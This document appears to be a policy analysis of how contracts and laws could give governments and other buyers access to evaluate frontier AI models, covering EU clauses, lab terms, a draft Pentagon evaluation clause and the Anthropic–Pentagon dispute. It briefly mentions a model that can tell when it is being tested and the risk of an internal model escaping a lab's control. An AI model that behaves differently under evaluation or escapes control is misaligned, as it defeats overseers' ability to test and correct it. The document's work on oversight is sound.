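The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement grew out of Amsterdam's. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025, producing a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. It also requires the supplier to cooperate with an audit by the buyer or on its behalf. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, which leave payment, intellectual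 property and general liability to the rest of the contract.

The full version calls for the supplier to help identify the main factors behind a particular result and what change to the input would have altered it. A supplier can do this for a simple scoring formula. For a product built on a frontier model, the supplier could change the input and see how the output changes, but neither it nor the lab can reliably trace the reasons for an answer. GSA demands only a summary of steps, which is easier to provide truthfully.

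The European clauses give buyers a clearer right to audit than the American ones, but GSA gives more detail on automated testing. Both sets of clauses apply to the company selling the system, so a buyer whose supplier licenses a model from a lab still needs the lab's cooperation.

### Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act addresses part of this problem. Suppose a company builds recruitment software, which the Act treats as high-risk, on a lab's model. Article 25(4) requires the company and the lab to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the company needs to comply.

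Suppliers that publish free, open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. A lab that gives away its model's weights therefore still falls under Article 25(4) if it supplies the model for a high-risk system. The drafters presumably thought that such models affect the finished product too much to exempt their developers.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act leaves the parties to decide how much "technical access" is necessary. A small software company has little power to negotiate this with a lab, because the lab can offer its standard documentation and refuse the sale if the company wants more. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which smaller companies could cite in negotiations. As passed in 2024, the Act's main list of fines did not include breaches of Article 25(4).

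The right also belongs to the maker of the high-risk system. An employer that buys the recruitment software gets no access to the lab under this article and would have to negotiate for it with the maker.

These duties will apply later than planned because the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already require most labs to provide documentation of their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on those models.

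### The labs' standard terms

An ordinary business customer gets much weaker audit rights than a government can demand. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 contained no general right to audit a model or the lab. Customers could get a separate data processing agreement with the audit term that EU data protection law requires, but that term covers how the lab treats the customer's data, not how the model behaves.

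Both labs also banned reverse engineering and using their services to develop competing models. A customer could still put its own test questions to a model and compare the answers, but adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to get past a model's safeguards, is harder. OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited it unless the company supports the work or the work follows OpenAI's rules on research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that such terms deter independent safety research, because a lab can suspend the account of a researcher who finds something embarrassing. They asked labs to promise not to punish good-faith research.

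Customers who use a model through a cloud provider must also follow the provider's terms. Amazon's terms let customers publish benchmark results if they include the information needed to repeat the test. The condition is reasonable, but it could force a customer to reveal test questions it wanted to keep secret.

Labs also decide when to retire a model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would shut down on 30 November and recommended a successor, according to Zava. That gave customers 61 days' notice, about twice GSA's minimum for a major version. But OpenAI planned to close its evaluation tool on 30 November too, so customers who tested models with it would also have had to replace the tool. Zava advises buyers to keep control of their test cases and to test the promised access during a pilot, while they can still walk away.

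### What public bodies have obtained

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much governments knew about the algorithms they used. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they sent public records requests to 42 agencies in 23 US states about six predictive programs, including tools for policing, bail decisions and child protection. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development.

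Some agencies withheld records because a contractor claimed trade secrecy or the agency had promised confidentiality. Others had never received the records. Brauneis and Goodman blamed this partly on governments' failure to ask for proper documentation when they acquired the programs. A contract clause could have required it. The programs they studied were simpler than today's language models, and an agency that fails to answer a records request may still know more than it discloses.

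More recent research suggests that better clauses would miss many purchases. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquired AI outside the usual purchasing process. Staff can sign up for a free tool or buy one cheaply enough to avoid a formal review, and a supplier can add AI to software the city already uses. Nobody may then have negotiated terms for the AI at all. Interviews in seven cities can't establish how common this is nationally. GSA was trying to solve a different problem, and its clause helps only if a contracting officer knows that the government is buying AI.

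## Whether a contract clause could secure access to frontier models

The GSA's clause lets agencies test a model only from the outside, so an agency that wants to examine the model itself or the lab's safeguards has to negotiate for more. The Pentagon may soon have a chance to negotiate. In July 2025 it awarded two-year AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*), so any replacements would start around mid-2027. The table sketches an evaluation clause for a replacement contract, with illustrative time limits and percentages.

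| Question | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The lab signs, even if the agency buys through a reseller or cloud provider. |
| Who evaluates? | The agency chooses from a list of organisations that both sides agreed on before signing. None may own shares in the lab or depend on it for income. |
| Which models? | Every version the government uses, with and without its safeguards, and every major replacement. The lab supplies a digital fingerprint of the weights. |
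| How deep? | Evaluators may question the model, read its chain of thought, fine-tune a copy, study its internal computations, search the lab's monitoring records for that model and interview staff. The weights stay on the lab's machines. |
| When? | For at least 20 working days before the government uses a new version, and again on request. An agency that skips an evaluation must give written reasons. |
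| Where? | At the lab's premises or over a secure connection, with the evaluators' own test software. |
| Who pays? | The agency pays the evaluators. The lab pays its own staff and provides computing time up to an agreed limit. |
| Who publishes? | The evaluators publish their conclusions after giving the lab 30 days to comment. The lab may redact trade secrets and security details, but the evaluators may say what kind of evidence is missing and whether their conclusions depend on it. |
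| What if the lab refuses? | The monthly fee falls by 10% for each week that evidence is late. After 30 days, the agency stops adopting new versions. After 60 days, the delay counts as a material breach. |

### How the terms would hold up

The agency appoints and pays the evaluators because the firms that assessed GCC High, which Microsoft hired and paid, allegedly shared their doubts only in private. But the agency may not be neutral either. Minnesota was prosecuting the drivers who wanted the Intoxilyzer's code, and officials who rely on a model may not want to hear that it is unsafe. Labs also have reason to worry about evaluators who answer to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the government's own AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office in November 2026, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An agreed list of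 evaluators gives both sides some protection, though a lab could use it to keep out its toughest critics.

The clause covers every version the government uses because the Intoxilyzer settlement gave experts only the current code in electronic form. For years, Huawei's evaluators could not match the code they read to the software in use, and the fingerprint deals with that problem. Evaluators would still need to test the filters and instructions around the model.

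A general right of "access" might be hard to enforce. In the dispute between 118 and IDS, the High Court would not order IDS to let a visitor in, partly because the contract was unclear about what the visitor could do there. The draft therefore lists what evaluators may do. It lets them search monitoring records themselves because Fujitsu's extracts from Horizon could hide the system's own actions. METR had a similar problem in October 2026, when it could see only the examples of monitoring that Anthropic's staff had chosen.

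The clause requires evaluation before use because FedRAMP found it hard to reject GCC High once agencies depended on it. Twenty working days may still be too short for a model that can tell when it is being tested, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4.6. Because Canada's standard audit clause went almost unused, an agency official must sign a written justification for skipping an evaluation, although the reasons given could be poor.

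Six evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, only 2.4% of the agency's spending under a $100 million-a-year contract. Working at the lab's premises should be acceptable if the evaluators can keep coming back, as the Huawei centre's staff could.

The clause lets evaluators publish their findings because banks' pooled audits of Amazon have told outsiders almost nothing. Redaction is a harder problem. In one of its November reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and it had a plausible reason. The agency could ask a second evaluator to read the unredacted version and say whether they would draw the same conclusions.

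The automatic deductions are modelled on Cornwall Council's contract with BT Cornwall, which the council could end because deductions for missed targets had reached an agreed threshold. The deadline runs from the evaluators' request, so a lab that kept sending incomplete answers would lose money even if it never openly refused. The two sides would probably disagree about what counts as complete, so the contract should name a technical expert to decide within days.

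An agency that depends on a model will be tempted to waive these penalties, just as FedRAMP gave way over GCC High. The Pentagon is in a better position than FedRAMP was, because it awarded contracts to four labs and could move work between them.

The draft sets no minimum score for models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules because the third-party audits and government purchasing conditions it proposed relied on methods that do not yet exist. A minimum score in a contract would have the same weakness. Evaluators can use a right of access without a minimum score, but officials then have to judge whether a result is bad enough to act on.

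### What a Pentagon contract is worth to a lab

Each of the July 2025 contracts had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. OpenAI's contract runs for two years, so it is worth at most about $100 million a year. That is about 0.2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales projected over a full year), which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The Pentagon may spend much less than the ceiling, because the four companies compete for individual orders, as Washington Technology reported in *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

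A lab would weigh that income against the cost of the clause. Hosting a few evaluators would cost little compared with delaying a release. Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year. Each week of delay would cost about $48 million, so two weeks would cost almost as much as the Pentagon could pay in a year. A lab would probably give up the contract before it let one customer hold up a general release. The draft therefore delays only the government's own use of a new version. The drawback is that the public might be using a model before the evaluators had finished testing it.

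These figures understate the government's influence, since some of it doesn't come from purchasing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a set of proposals from the American advocacy group ARI, states that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If a lab already has to wait for officials, evaluators could work during that time without extending the delay.

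### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried and failed to make Anthropic accept a contract term on how the military could use Claude. The term did not concern who could examine the model, but the dispute is the clearest test so far of a large customer's power over a lab.

Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused two days later, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later court ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny.

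The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic in the ordinary way. Instead, President Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's evidence for these actions "slim". On 27 August the judge, Rita Lin, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

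The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a separate 2018 law on the security of government purchases, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", and so might stop Claude from working in an operation Anthropic disliked. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The majority also held that the law does not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement might have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

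On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

So far, Anthropic has kept its terms and lost the customer. The appeals court that refused in April to suspend the exclusion considered the financial threat small, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon showed it was willing to give up a frontier model, which makes its threat to terminate more credible than the same threat from most banks. Leaving was slow, though.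 In March, officials set a limit of 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, but *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) described the removal as still under way in late September. The lawsuits may have slowed it.

An evaluation clause could have addressed part of the Pentagon's fear by having evaluators compare each new version of Claude with the old one and report whether it had begun to refuse military tasks. The evaluators could not have settled which uses the contract should allow. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

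The dispute may also make labs less willing to accept such a clause. A lab could fear that officials would use an evaluator's findings to label it a security risk after an unrelated argument. The contract could allow the agency to use the findings only for decisions about the contract, with an exception for serious and immediate dangers. But this restriction might not stop officials from acting under a separate law.

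### Cloud hosts, investors, insurers and groups of customers

Cloud providers are in some ways better placed than the Pentagon to secure access to frontier models, because many labs rent the machines on which they train models and run them for internal use. A provider's contract could require an evaluation before a very large training run, even if the model never becomes a product. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in labs and earn money by renting them computing power, and if only one provider imposed this condition, it could lose the lab to a competitor. The condition also would not apply to a company that trains models in its own data centres, as Google does.

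Investors have the most influence just before they invest, when they could ask for an outside evaluation as they might ask for an audit of the accounts. Afterwards, their power depends on their votes, and founders often keep control. Investors also profit from fast releases, while people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

An insurer has a stronger reason to want an honest evaluation, because it pays if something goes wrong. However, it would probably cap or exclude the largest losses, and a lab has little reason to buy cover for harm it would not have to pay for. A change in liability law could give labs a reason. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Labs would then need more insurance, and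 insurers could make access to the models a condition of cover.

Customers could also act together. Fifty companies that each spent $20 million a year would account for $1 billion, or 2% of OpenAI's revenue, which is ten times the Pentagon's maximum share. One evaluation could serve all of them if they used the same model. European banks already share audits of cloud providers, but regulators require banks to have audit rights, and most companies that buy AI have no such duty to bring them together. Customers would need legal advice before threatening a joint boycott, because that could break competition law. Sharing the cost of an evaluation that each customer's contract already allows would be safer.

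### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Labs' most serious objection to deep access is that someone could steal the weights. Under the draft clause, evaluators would run experiments on the lab's machines and never receive a copy of the weights. They could also undergo the same background checks as the lab's staff, or obtain government security clearances. Clearances can take months, as they did at the Huawei centre, so an agency would have to choose and clear its evaluators well before it needed them.

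Some risk would remain, because an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its internal computations has more opportunity to steal something than an ordinary user. But the lab's own researchers already have such access. If, for illustration, 500 of them have it, six evaluators would increase the number of people with this access by about 1%. An outsider may be easier to recruit as a spy, but a small resident team would probably add only modestly to a risk the lab already manages.

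Trade secrets are harder to protect because an evaluator can't forget what they have learned. METR works with several competing labs, and its staff could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. A lab could insist that evaluators not work on a competitor's models for a year. That would protect its secrets but keep scarce specialists from evaluating other labs' models, so it might be better to limit the ban to people who have seen the lab's training methods.

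A contract could address the objection about delay by letting evaluators start on a nearly finished version while the lab completes its own tests. They would then need to recheck only what changed before release, which works if the changes are small. If the lab retrains the model in the last week, the evaluators may have to repeat much of their work, and the government would have to wait or use a version they had not fully tested.

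### Training runs and models that never go on sale

Even a clause that overcame all these objections would mainly cover the service the customer buys. Some of the risks that concern METR arise earlier, when AI agents work inside a lab or speed up its research. A lab could use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. If that model escaped the lab's control, it could harm people who were never customers.

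A contract can cover more than the product if the supplier agrees, as when buyers sometimes set conditions on how a supplier treats its workers. The Pentagon could argue that it needs to know about an internal model that wrote code or training data for the model it buys, since flaws in the first could pass to the second. It would have a much weaker argument for examining a model that contributed nothing to the product, and it would have no contractual right over a new lab that had not yet sold it anything.

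Access also depends on the contract continuing. When the Pentagon excluded Claude, it would have lost any contractual right to evaluate later versions, while Anthropic would have been free to keep developing them. The threat of termination puts pressure on a lab, but once the contract ends, the customer knows less and the public is no safer. The parties could agree that the right continues for a year or two after termination, although a lab that had lost the income would have little reason to accept that.

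### Placing evaluators inside labs by law

A law can cover internal models and labs that sell nothing to the government. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to writing the draft clause's access into law. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline on 19 November 2026 and draft text on 2 December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

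| Proposal | Who would evaluate | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government staff inside the lab | If it judged the model unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | If the model were dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards |
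| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators, whom labs could pay | If the model posed an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

Such laws can carry penalties far larger than anything in a purchase contract. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, would have exposed a lab to penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Ten days at that rate for a single violation would equal the most the Pentagon could pay a lab in a year under one of its 2025 contracts.

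Amodei has also called for evaluators inside labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A customer could hardly demand this wait through a contract, because it would apply before the lab has a product to sell.

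David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Such critics worry that large companies will support rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. If complying cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of OpenAI's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models and paying for the evaluators with public money. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to give evaluators desks and computing time.

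A lab can also use its influence to weaken the rules. Anthropic's confidential October draft of an AI safety bill would have let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have had to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put the company's business interests first and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This episode is better evidence of capture than Amodei's support for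 evaluators inside labs, because those evaluators would expose Anthropic to more scrutiny.

Government evaluators would not depend on labs for fees, but they could come under political pressure. The reports about the testing centre suggest this is already a concern. Evaluators who work at one lab for years may also grow sympathetic to it. Congress could reduce both risks by giving evaluators fixed terms, rotating them between labs and protecting their right to publish.

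For now, labs have made only voluntary promises. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but they set no date for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will choose the auditors, and presumably pay them. An agency could make this promise more useful by requiring the auditor's full report, and a meeting with the auditor, as a condition of its next purchase. This would be a realistic first step because it would require much less of a lab than the draft clause does.

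Contracts could also take effect sooner than the SAFE AI Act, which has only one Republican backer. Most of the act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not start work until July 2028. The Pentagon could add an evaluation clause about a year sooner, in the contracts that replace the 2025 ones.
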